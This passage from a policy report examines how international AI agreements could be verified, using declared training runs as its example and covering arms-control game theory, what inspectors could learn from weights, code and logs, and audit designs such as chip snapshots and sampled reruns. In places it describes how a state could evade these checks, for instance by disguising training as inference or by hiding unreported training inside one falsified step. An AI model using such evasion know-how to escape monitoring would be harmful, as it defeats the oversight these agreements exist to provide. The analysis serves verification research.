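# Verifying AI Agreements While Protecting Commercial and State Secrets

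## What an AI inspection would check and which secrets it would touch

Verification means checking whether the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Arms control has depended on it for decades, with inspectors counting missiles and visiting factories, and governments photographing one another's territory from orbit. International agreements on artificial intelligence would need something similar, because rivals could hardly see from outside whether a state was keeping a promise to train no model above a certain size, or to keep its civilian computers out of military work. Inspecting data centres, program code and trained models would settle the matter, but these are among the things that companies and governments guard most closely, since a rival who got a good look could copy them or plan an attack on them.

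The Prover is the state or company whose compliance is in question, and the Verifier is the state, body or firm that checks it. In a treaty with equal obligations, each state is both, so each must grant the others any right of access it claims for itself.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) compares verifying AI agreements to nuclear arms control and attributes its difficulty to the scale of the industry, the complexity of the technology, and geopolitics. The industry extends from chip factories through cloud computing firms to AI developers and their users, and most of them have economic or political reasons to restrict what others know about their work.

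### A running example: declaring large training runs

Suppose two states agree to declare every training run that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold chosen only for illustration. A training run is the long calculation in which computers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a model until it does its task well. Each declaration gives the run's location, dates and total number of operations. The Verifier then has to check that the declared totals are right and that the Prover has left no run out. Finding omissions is much harder, because it concerns every computer the Prover owns or rents, including those the Verifier doesn't know about.

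There are two ways to arrive at the total, and they draw on different secrets. One starts from the hardware:

computation = number of chips × seconds of running × peak speed of one chip × share of that peak achieved

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, peaks at roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run job might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 10²⁶ operations take 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws about 40 megawatts, as much as about 30,000 American homes. Newer chips lower these figures, but a run of this size is still a large industrial operation.

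The other way starts from the model, with a rule of thumb for ordinary language models:

computation ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations, for a total of about six. A company that hands over N and D tells its competitors how big its model is and how much text it was trained on. The product alone reveals far less. A total of 10²⁶ operations fits a model with one trillion parameters trained on about 17 trillion tokens, but it equally fits a model half that size trained on twice the text. So even in this simple agreement, the Verifier can ask for the same fact in a form that exposes more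 or less.

Other agreements would need other checks. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of claims a Prover might have to demonstrate: that certain chips do only inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and no training; that the model in use on certain machines is the one that passed agreed tests; that a training run follows agreed code and data. The inference claim matters for the running example because the obvious way to hide a training run is to say its chips are serving customers. Amodo is a hardware engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it has a stake in the field. It acknowledges that some tools work for several claims and others for only one, and that engineers still need governments and companies to tell them which claims matter most.

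### What there is to inspect

An inspector checking the declarations could look at eight kinds of thing.

| Object | What it is | What it would add to the check | What else it could give away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The processors that do the arithmetic of training. | Their number and type put a ceiling on the computation a site can do. | Suppliers, stocks, and any purchases that broke export controls. |
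| Buildings | The data centres that house the chips, with their cooling plant and power lines. | Their size shows where a large run could take place. | Sites worth attacking, and the layout of their defences. |
| Power use | The electricity a site draws from hour to hour. | Months of heavy draw fit a training run, though a busy inference site can look similar. | Running costs and spare capacity. |
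| Code | The programs that define the model and steer its training. | It shows what kind of job the chips are doing. | The developer's methods. |
| Training data | The text, images and other material from which the model learns. | Its volume gives D. | Customer records, licensed works, classified documents. |
| Training log | The record of a run, including settings, errors, speed and saved versions of the model. | It gives the duration and speed of the run, and so the total. | What the developer tried, what failed and what worked. |
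| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained AI model. | Their count gives N. | The model itself, since whoever copies the weights has it. |
| Staff | The engineers and managers who plan and carry out the run. | They may know of runs that appear in no declaration. | Whatever else they know, including unrelated projects. |

A Verifier can learn something about the buildings, and perhaps their power supply, without anyone's permission. It can use satellites and a state's other monitoring tools, which arms controllers call national technical means. These could find a new 40-megawatt site but could not show whether it trains a model or serves one. To learn that, the Verifier needs the Prover's cooperation or a source inside. Amodo expects any workable scheme to rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and audits as well as technical tools. That seems right, particularly for the running example,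 because equipment installed at declared sites can confirm what happens there but cannot detect a site the Prover never declared.

### Commercial secrets and state secrets

Harack distinguishes commercial secrets from state secrets by whom the holder fears. A company fears that competitors will learn the insights its advantage depends on, and a state fears that other states will find and exploit weaknesses in its industrial or military systems.

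The most valuable commercial secrets are the settings, data mixtures and engineering techniques that make one developer's model better than another's for the same money. If they leak, the developer loses its lead and its investors lose money, while customers may even gain from cheaper competition. If customer data leaked, the hospitals, banks and individuals whose records pass through AI companies' machines would suffer most, although they had no part in the agreement and no say in the inspection. Costs are also sensitive, because a supplier who knows what a developer pays for chips and electricity can bargain harder, and so can a large client who knows how much it costs to answer a request.

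Exposing state secrets can put military operations, AI systems and people at risk. If an inspector learns which military tasks a model performs, the armed forces that rely on it lose the advantage of surprise, and an opponent can prepare. Knowledge of a security weakness, such as an unguarded connection or a flaw in the software that separates users' work, would let an attacker steal the weights or sabotage a run, harming everyone who depends on that system. The location of an important site matters most in wartime, when an attack on it could endanger people who work there or live nearby.

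Several things an inspector would check are both commercial and state secrets. Model weights are a company's main product, and a hostile government that copied them would have a capable model without the cost of training one. Data centres can also hold both kinds of secret. If a cloud firm rents machines to a bank and a defence ministry in the same building, an inspector sent to check the bank's machines is already close to the ministry's. The word "Prover" also tends to obscure the different incentives of governments and companies. A government signs the treaty, but a private company often owns the secrets and would bear the loss, so the government might bargain away more than the company would, or the company might resist access that its government has already promised.

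The Verifier also has secrets to protect. Harack observes that a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a Prover who saw the questions in advance could train the model to pass it. In the running example, if the Verifier demands to see one particular warehouse, the Prover learns that somebody suspected it and may begin to ask how they knew.

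### Intrusiveness and exposure

It helps to split inspection "access" into intrusiveness and exposure, though negotiators often speak of it as a single quantity. Intrusiveness is how far a measure reaches into the Prover's sites, systems and staff. Exposure is the sensitive information that a measure reveals beyond the fact being verified.

An inspection that requires more physical access does not necessarily expose more secrets. An inspector standing beside a rack of chips in the middle of a run has crossed a border, passed the guards and entered one of the best-protected rooms in the building, yet learns almost nothing about what the chips are computing, because a rack training a language model looks much like one forecasting the weather. If the Prover instead sends a copy of the training log, nobody enters the site, but a competent engineer reading the log may be able to learn what the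 developer found through months of trial and error.

Physical access still carries some risk. A visitor can count racks, note the make of the cooling equipment and see where the cameras point, and a dishonest one might leave a device behind. These risks concern the security of the site more than the content of its work, so a defence ministry may fear a visit that would not worry a software company. Governments may also object to the intrusion itself, on grounds of sovereignty, even when it would reveal almost nothing.

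Human inspectors also notice things outside their task and remember them afterwards, and Harack bases much of the case for automated checking on this drawback. Code can run a check and keep only the result, and both sides can read all of the code before it runs. This is a good argument, but Harack accepts that it depends on the security of the machine that runs the code. Today's commercial hardware for computing on private data is probably good enough for work of low or medium sensitivity, such as commercial models, but its designers never meant it to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

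Engineers have proposed several tools designed to verify AI agreements while revealing little secret information. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that runs agreed code on data that the machine's owner and operator cannot read. A cryptographic commitment is a short fingerprint (a hash) that fixes the content of data without revealing it, so a Prover who commits to a training log in March cannot substitute a doctored one in June. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true, for example that a run stayed below 10²⁶ operations, and reveals nothing else. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data passing through a cable. A neutral data centre is a computing site secured by both sides, where they can test one side's secret data. Amodo describes the common aim as "structured transparency", in which the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check,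 and the Prover keeps back the weights, the training and customer data, the test sets and any unrelated details of its infrastructure.

### The state of US-China talks on AI

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have no agreement of this kind. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to open a new round of discussions on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported former officials' view that such talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A Chinese negotiator would worry about much the same thing. On 28 July, by Amodo's account, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side notify the other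 of AI incidents that could affect national security, and spoke of "moving from opaque to more transparency", according to *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (Sedensky, 2026). Those talks did not cover export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Later that week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the governments set up a regular AI dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. The official Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes nothing on inspection or verification.

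The November meetings added little that anyone could check. Bessent expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, but it carried no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Xi and President Donald Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Checking it would presumably mean looking inside military command systems, where both have the most to hide. Trump also spoke of "minimum guardrails" for AI, but the leaders had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders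 Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The incident channel relies on each state to report on itself, and two days before the Shenzhen meeting EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff it or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In the same week Washington tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad, which gives Beijing one more reason to keep an inspector from counting its chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

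## Theory: when the openness an agreement needs makes it unacceptable

The world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of everything the world produced. Much of that money goes on keeping up with rivals, so two rivals who both agreed to arm less could save money and preserve the balance between them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states hardly ever do this because the inspections needed would reveal too much. They think the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole story, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side in to look. But access that would prove compliance may also show a rival where a state's bases are weak or what other weapons it holds, and the state may prefer an arms race to that exposure. Coe and Vaynman call this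 problem the transparency–security trade-off, and several writers on AI agreements have since taken up the idea.

### The players and their moves

The model has a Verifier and a Prover (Coe and Vaynman call them A and B), and in its basic version only the Prover can arm. The two are dividing something they both want, such as territory or influence, which is worth 1 in total in every period. Each period runs as follows:

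1. The Verifier either takes a costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own, or offers the Prover a share. The costly action ends the game.
2. The Prover chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also ends the game in conflict.
3. If it has accepted, the Prover chooses whether to invest secretly in new arms.
4. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of it at once and the Prover can demand a larger share. If it fails, the Verifier may still receive a signal that the Prover tried.

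That signal is more likely when the Prover is open, because inspections or reports then add to the Verifier's own spies, satellites and other means. The model has no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman say a modest number would change little, but frequent ones would make agreements harder to sustain, because even an honest Prover might be punished.

With no agreement, the Prover arms and keeps inspectors out because it would do worse in a conflict if it were open. It isn't hiding the arming, which both sides take for granted. A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq, which had already given up its banned weapons, obstructed inspectors before the 2003 war largely for this reason.

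### An agreement without inspectors

Some agreements can rely on the Verifier's own intelligence. In the model, such an agreement is possible if and only if

δ × [λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × S ≥ δ × λ × G − k

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The weight a payoff in the next period carries today | 0.9 |
| λ | The chance that one period's investment in arms succeeds | 0.1 |
| k | The cost of that investment | 0.05 |
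| S | The surplus, meaning what the two sides together save by avoiding arming and conflict | 1 |
| G | What the Prover gains by arming successfully, compared with what it gets if the Verifier catches and punishes it | 5 |
| τ | The chance that the Verifier detects an attempt that has failed | to find |

The left-hand side is what the Prover risks by cheating, and the right-hand side is its temptation to cheat. The Verifier can offer at most the whole surplus as a reward for compliance, because if it offered more, it would be better off with no agreement. It withdraws the reward if the arming succeeds and so becomes public (probability λ), or if the arming fails and the Verifier detects the attempt (probability τ × (1 − λ)).

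With the invented numbers in the table, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 − 0.05 = 0.40. The other side is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) = 0.09 + 0.81τ. The agreement therefore holds if τ is at least 0.31 ÷ 0.81, or about 0.38. A Verifier that misses six failed attempts in ten can still deter cheating, because the Prover would risk losing an agreement it values. But the required detection chance rises steeply with the gain from successful arming. If that gain were 8 instead of 5, the Verifier would need a detection chance of about 0.72.

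Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state reveals its strength immediately so that it can use it in bargaining, an assumption that fits AI badly. A state that had secretly trained a powerful model might well keep it secret and use it to speed up its own research, and the Verifier would then have to rely on detection alone.

### Adding inspectors

Now suppose the Verifier's own intelligence detects nothing, so that all of τ has to come from access. If inspectors could learn only whether the Prover was arming, the model would always allow an agreement, however great the temptation, because the Prover could open up as far as necessary at no cost to itself. (This result assumes that a state can't get far with its arming in a single period, and that inspections cost little to run.)

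In practice, access also improves the Verifier's prospects in a conflict, and an agreement then has to meet two conditions. The transparency requirement is the same inequality as before, using the detection chance with inspectors present, and with S and G adjusted because the Verifier could now strike while the Prover's doors are open. The security requirement, slightly rearranged from the paper, is

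V + [λ × N + (1 − λ) × P − k ÷ δ] ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − δ)

V is what the Verifier could get by turning on the Prover while the Prover is open. The bracket is what the Prover could expect if it expelled the inspectors and armed in plain view: N if the arming works and P if it doesn't, minus the cost. The right-hand side is the value of everything in dispute, now and in future. The agreement must give each side at least as much as it could get by breaking out, so it can work only if those two amounts add up to no more than the total value in dispute. Openness raises V, which eventually pushes the sum above that total.

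In the example, everything in dispute is worth 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. Suppose a conflict while the Prover is closed to inspection would leave the Verifier with 7 and the Prover with 2, destroying 1. Suppose also that a newly armed Prover would have 7. These figures match the earlier surplus of 1 and gain of 5. The bracket is then 0.7 + 1.8 − 0.06 = 2.44, so V can be at most 7.56. Inspections can therefore improve the Verifier's prospects by at most 0.56.

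Whether that is enough depends on how much information inspections leak. Suppose that inspections with a detection chance of τ also reduce the Prover's prospects in a conflict by r × τ and improve the Verifier's by the same amount, where r is the leak rate.

| Leak rate r | Lowest detection chance that deters cheating | Highest the Prover can safely allow | Agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | no limit | Yes |
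| 1 | 0.43 | 0.56 | Yes, between the two |
| 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 | Only just |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.28 | None |

At a leak rate of 2, any inspections strict enough to deter the Prover from cheating would also tempt the Verifier to exploit what it learned. No level of openness works, even though both sides would be better off with an agreement and neither has cheated. The minimum chance of detection needed to deter cheating also rises slightly with the leak rate, because a Prover weakened by inspection has more to gain from arming. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm and both inspect. If the trade-off is too severe for either state, they can't reach an agreement that opens both to inspection.

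In these terms, secure enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and the other tools proposed for AI are attempts to lower r. Coe and Vaynman expect r to depend on what an agreement limits and what else is nearby. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can check a ban on producing bomb material at a handful of sites. To check that a state wasn't turning existing material into bombs, inspectors might have to search many military bases for work that looks much like ordinary explosives testing.

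### Tests against history

Coe and Vaynman compare their predictions with three contexts: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. They say they picked these because the periods, weapons and states differ widely.

The interwar case is the clearest, since the same governments agreed to limit large warships but reached no treaty on their own air or land forces. The Washington and London naval treaties needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. Air and land forces were harder to track, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers and conscription gave a country trained men it could call up at short notice. Inspectors could have monitored both, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused to admit them. Its stocks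 of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty feared revealing "the bareness of the cupboard", which would have shown France that Britain's promise of protection against Germany was worth little. American officials worried about what Japan might learn of the defences of the Philippines.

The Cold War evidence includes two cases in which talks failed at first but later succeeded, one after satellites improved and the other after negotiators devised narrower inspections.

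This is good evidence that officials weighed the trade-off and sometimes acted on it, but much weaker evidence of how often the trade-off prevents agreements. Coe and Vaynman chose the three contexts knowing how each had turned out, and all are famous, expensive and well documented. They point out that these arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The reasons officials wrote down may also mislead, because an official who dislikes an agreement for some other reason can always object that inspectors are spies.

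Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine all twenty-four types of weapon technology that they identify in the modern era, which avoids the problem of picking cases. They sort the technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and by how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and they will see other secrets along the way when the technology is widely used. Technologies with both drawbacks fall into a "dead zone", as Vaynman and Volpe call it, which includes drones, cyber weapons and space systems. States have agreed limits on almost none of the technologies in this zone. Vaynman and Volpe still had to judge where each technology belonged, and some of those judgments were surely close.

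*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) places AI in general in the dead zone but makes an exception for superintelligence, meaning AI that would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which are easy to spot, and a government could keep military AI work out of those buildings so that inspectors wouldn't see it. Keeping military work elsewhere is practical, but the rest of the argument is less convincing because the biggest commercial training runs use the same kind of data centre.

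### Rival explanations

Older studies of arms control mostly blamed domestic politics for the failure of agreements. A president may sign a treaty that the legislature, the armed forces or the next president won't accept. Other scholars have argued that the United States avoided limits when it valued nuclear superiority, or sought them only on weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead.

Coe and Vaynman reply that the trade-off underlies the domestic quarrel. Each government refuses inspections strict enough to satisfy the other country's hawks, so the hawks always have grounds to object. They also argue that even people who believe in superiority should want an agreement that preserved their country's lead, because it would save money. That argument works if the rival would agree to give up its chance to catch up, which would be a large concession. The argument about hawks assumes that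 good enough monitoring would win them over, but some hawks oppose any agreement with the enemy.

Coe and Vaynman also considered whether the interwar powers were trying to limit offensive weapons and spare defensive ones. The governments did discuss the distinction, but each described the weapons it relied on as defensive, and they found little sign in the records that the distinction decided anything.

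Even before secrecy becomes an issue, governments may not want an agreement at all. Weisiger (2024) observes in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that leaders in Washington, Beijing and Moscow have not thought the consequences of going without one serious enough to worry about. In the Cold War, leaders changed their minds only after the Cuban Missile Crisis. A government that seems eager also invites the other side to demand concessions on other issues, so each has a reason to look indifferent. This does not contradict the model, which starts from two states that would both gain from an agreement, but it means that better inspection technology might go unused.

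Vaynman's later *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) takes a more hopeful view of domestic politics, arguing that political upheaval in one country can make arms control more likely because it makes rivals less sure of their beliefs about each other. A government that is certain its rival will cheat won't negotiate. After a change of leader, it may think the rival has an even chance of cooperating, and that can be enough to try an agreement, provided the monitoring is strict. States that had trusted each other respond to new doubt by replacing an informal understanding with a written agreement that requires little more than reports. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. The trade-off remains part of this account, which focuses on when states are willing to tolerate it.

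### What AI does to the trade-off

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the theory to a US-China agreement very like the running example. Daley, chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, accepts that large runs are fairly easy to see, but warns that an inspector checking one could learn how fast the country can mobilise its computers and where the bottlenecks are.

AI can also help the inspector, but Daley doubts that this makes agreement easier. Software that can spot an undeclared run in a mass of records can also find other information in them. Even if the records gave only a total for each declared run, the series might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Combined with data on power use, job advertisements and satellite images, those totals might show when the next model is due. The Verifier can also store the records and re-examine them with better software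 years later, so the Prover has to guard against methods of analysis that don't exist yet.

Daley expects a vicious circle. The Prover fears what the Verifier might infer and hands over less, which leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this doubt to demand stricter checks, which renew the fear of spying. Daley thinks domestic politics and the trade-off worsen each other, whereas Coe and Vaynman treat domestic disputes mainly as a result of the trade-off. Daley cites the long argument over banning nuclear tests as a precedent. Opponents of a ban stressed, correctly, that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavern would barely register on seismographs, but nobody knew for certain how practical such a test would be.

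Daley's remedy is "filterability". The checking equipment should separate the fact being checked from everything else, and the Prover should be able to verify what the equipment collected, kept and passed on. Daley says that whether this could work against a hostile state is conjecture.

The worked example suggests that the circle isn't inevitable. Better analysis of inspection records raises the leak rate, as Daley fears, but better analysis of satellite images and trade data raises the chance of detection without any access. If that chance reached 0.38, the agreement would need no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman suspect that agreements became more common in the late twentieth century because this kind of detection improved. Daley gives no measurements to show which effect is larger for AI.

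### When the secret is know-how

Coe and Vaynman had military secrets in mind, such as the layout of a base, which help the Verifier only in a conflict. Knowing how to train a better model helps the Verifier even without one, and even if it complies with the agreement. For example, an agreement to declare large training runs does not stop the Verifier from applying what its inspectors learned to its own next run.

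Know-how is also hard to take back. In the model, a Prover that expels the inspectors recovers its old position in a conflict. That may be roughly right for information about troop movements, which soon goes out of date, but a rival that has learned a training method keeps it. A Verifier could therefore join an agreement mainly for the inspections and leave once it has learned enough. The danger may even begin before the agreement. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that building verification devices together could mean sharing detailed knowledge of each side's chips.

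The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) can be used to estimate the loss roughly, although the paper counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not leaked secrets. It models a pause in AI development in which the trailing state advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's ideas. If a leader six months ahead stopped work, its rival would need about twelve months to catch up, because there is less to absorb as the gap narrows. If inspections doubled the rate at which ideas spread, that time would fall to about eight months in the simplest version of the model. The leader would then have less time to respond to a secret breakout, so deterrence would require almost 50% more monitoring, which could itself leak more know-how.

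### When one side expects to stay ahead

Daley's argument assumes that neither country expects a small lead to become permanent. A government that did expect this would have little reason to sign, because advance warning of its training runs would help the other side most.

In the worked example, a small improvement in the leader's prospects without an agreement sharply reduces the room for one. If the Verifier is the leader and its expected payoff without an agreement rises from 7 to 7.5, the surplus falls by half, to 0.5, and the detection chance needed to deter the Prover rises from 0.38 to 0.88. The security ceiling stays at 7.56, so if inspections raised that payoff by more than 0.06, the Verifier would rather break the agreement. If the Prover is the leader, it also has the most know-how to lose.

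*The Manhattan Trap* draws the opposite conclusion from the same high stakes. It argues that if racing to superintelligence risks war or loss of control over the system, the winner may lose as well, so states would accept a good deal of leakage to avoid the race. The arithmetic supports this. With a surplus of 2 and everything else in the first inequality unchanged, a detection chance of 0.14 is enough. But governments would accept the leakage only if they believed in the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a choice between racing and pausing in which a wider gap makes the frontrunner more likely to win. It allows that a frontrunner may pause from a position of strength, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners. A frontrunner that was sure of winning and had little fear of superintelligence would still refuse an agreement, however little the inspectors could see.

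## Analysis of AI artefacts: what an inspector could learn from weights, code and logs

Coe and Vaynman's model treats the leak from an inspection as a single number. For an AI developer, it matters a great deal what leaks, because some of its secrets are a billion times larger than others. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 8 trillion bits. If the only way out of the building were a link carrying 10 kilobits a second, copying them would take about 25 years. A key idea about how to train the model might fit in a paragraph of 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits, which the same link would carry in under a second.

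The sizes below are rough estimates for a training run like the one in the running example, which processes 17 trillion tokens in a million steps over 100 days. They assume ten readings per step in the training log and one power reading a second.

| Artefact | Approximate size | Time to leak at 10 kilobits a second | Could a person carry it out in memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | 290 trillion bits | 900 years | No |
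| Weights | 8 trillion bits | 25 years | No |
| Training code | 480 million bits | 13 hours | The methods, but not the text |
| Training log, without the saved versions of the model | 320 million bits | 9 hours | The lessons and a few figures |
| Power trace | 140 million bits | 4 hours | The general pattern |
| Architecture and settings | 24,000 bits | 2 seconds | Yes, with some effort |
| Data mixture | 24,000 bits | 2 seconds | Yes, with some effort |
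| One key idea | 8,000 bits | Under a second | Easily |

The figure for code comes from Claude Code, a programming tool whose source code Anthropic mistakenly published in March 2026, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (2026). The file was 59.8 megabytes and held about 512,000 lines, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026), and thousands of developers were analysing copies within hours. Claude Code is a product, and a developer's training code may be longer or shorter.

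A limit on data flow can therefore protect the weights and the raw training text. It protects code and logs only if the link is open briefly, and it does not protect settings, mixtures and ideas. Even for weights the limit has to be strict, because at a megabit a second the trillion-parameter model could be copied out in 93 days, less time than it took to train. The limit must also cover whatever people carry, since the model's 8 trillion bits fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

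To keep ideas from leaking, the two sides would have to restrict the kind of message that can leave. If the checking program can send out only a yes or no for each declared run, someone would have to rig it beforehand and would then need 8,000 runs to leak one paragraph. By contrast, an inspector who has read the material can remember the idea and pass it on.

### What a skilled reader could learn

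Anyone who obtains the weights can run the model, remove its safety training, search at leisure for inputs that make it misbehave, and recover some passages of training text that it has memorised. The number and dimensions of the blocks of weights also reveal much of the architecture. But the weights reveal little about how the developer made them, because they don't record failed experiments or the order in which data was used. Their commercial value fades as rivals catch up. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the cycle of change in AI capabilities at 6 to 24 months, and stolen weights would probably give a competitor an advantage for about that long. A military opponent would want them for as long as the model stayed in service, because an attack that worked on the copy would probably work on the original.

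The architecture and settings include the number and width of the model's layers, how much text it processes between updates to its weights during training, and how large each update is. A rival who knew these details could skip many of the trial runs that the developer paid for. Most of them go out of date with the model, though a good choice often carries over to the next one.

Training code contains the methods for splitting a model across thousands of chips, keeping them busy and recovering when one fails. It also contains the scoring rules for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. A rival's engineer on an inspection visit couldn't memorise half a million lines of code, but could spot an unfamiliar technique and rebuild it at home. The technique might stay useful for several generations of models, unless it depends on a chip the rival doesn't have.

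The data mixture describes how much of the training text comes from web pages, program code, mathematics or other models, and how the developer filtered and ordered it. An inspector could easily remember the percentages, which are hard to work out from the finished model. They may stay useful for years because developers reuse good sources and filters, but a rival would still have to obtain the text. The list of sources can also embarrass a developer that used copyrighted books or customers' records.

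The training log is probably the most instructive artefact for its size. An engineer can see where the errors stopped falling, when the run broke down, and which change of settings fixed it. With logs from a series of small runs, an engineer could also estimate how quickly performance improves with computation, and so roughly how good the next model will be. That forecast is of little use once the model is released. Knowledge of what failed stays useful for longer because a rival can use it to avoid repeating the same experiments, and an inspector could remember the main lessons.

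A site's layout shows how the developer connects its chips, and an observant visitor could sketch it from memory years later. The layout stays valuable for the life of the building, both to a competitor planning a similar one and to an enemy planning an attack. Hourly power readings would show roughly when a training run began and ended. Readings taken many times a second might also show individual training steps and the pauses for saving the model. An engineer could use these to estimate how efficiently the site works.

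### What an audit of a training run must see

To check the declared total for a run, the Verifier needs evidence that the stated chips, program and quantity of data really produced the model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early design for this, which works as follows:

1. Built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model in its memory.
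2. The Prover keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the training data, the settings and versions of the weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. For each snapshot they find, the Prover must supply the hash of a transcript that explains it.
4. The two sides securely retrain parts of the run from the transcript and check that the result matches the snapshot.

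A snapshot that doesn't match any transcript suggests an undeclared run. Governments would also track chips from the factory so that a Prover couldn't train on machines the inspectors didn't know about.

The transcript contains nearly everything a competitor would want to steal, so Shavit's design has the Prover hand over hashes and has the retraining done securely, so that the inspector sees only the result. Shavit presented the design as a set of open problems and noted that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features.

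Rerunning everything would cost as much as the original training, so the Verifier has to sample. If the Prover has falsified k steps and the Verifier reruns each step with probability p, the chance of missing them all is

(1 − p)^k

If the Verifier reruns one step in a thousand, a Prover that falsified 10,000 steps will escape detection in only about one audit in 22,000, but a Prover that falsified 100 will escape in nine audits out of ten. That may be enough to check the bulk of a long run but not to catch a small amount of forbidden training data. A Prover might also hide weeks of unreported training in one false step, so the Verifier should also rerun any step that changed the model by a suspiciously large amount.

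Several later designs keep the transcript but reduce the work of checking it. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has the training program take a signed fingerprint of the model at every step, by combining the weights in fixed proportions and hashing the result. Each step must start from the fingerprint that ended the previous step, so the Prover can't easily swap in another model between them. A change that the fingerprint missed would have to alter a great many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch with an occasional rerun. The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters, 500 times fewer than the trillion-parameter model in the example, and the method slowed training by at most 19 per cent and used at most 11 per cent more memory.

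Liu and Sharma designed the system for checking research papers, and verifying a treaty would be harder. In both settings they consider, the Verifier has the final model, which a leading company would refuse to give to a rival state. Their fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot forge the output of disguised software running on the trainer's own machines, which is a strong assumption when the trainer is a government with its own hackers.

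Verification is also difficult because large training runs seldom give exactly the same numbers twice, even when everyone is honest. *OVIG* (2026) therefore compares the corrections computed during training and allows for small numerical differences. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) also uses a tolerance in its method for checking proprietary fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). A secure enclave recomputes a few layers of the model over a few steps and compares the results with hashes recorded earlier, so the auditor doesn't need to see the weights. In both methods, the tolerance must be wide enough for an honest Prover to pass but narrow enough to prevent useful cheating.

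Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal the least, but they are still too slow. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second for each update of a model with 10 million parameters, and the model in the example has 100,000 times as many.

None of these newer methods can detect a run if the Prover kept no transcript of it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat that as a separate task. Trusted computers would rerun samples of the declared work, while power meters and other sensors provided an independent estimate of the site's total work. If the declared jobs added up to less than that estimate, some work would be undeclared. Unlike Shavit's snapshots, these sensors don't depend on security features inside the chips, so engineers could fit them to existing sites. But Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies they describe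 still have to be built or properly tested. Sensors precise enough for this comparison may also expose how efficiently the site runs.

### Thefts and leaks so far

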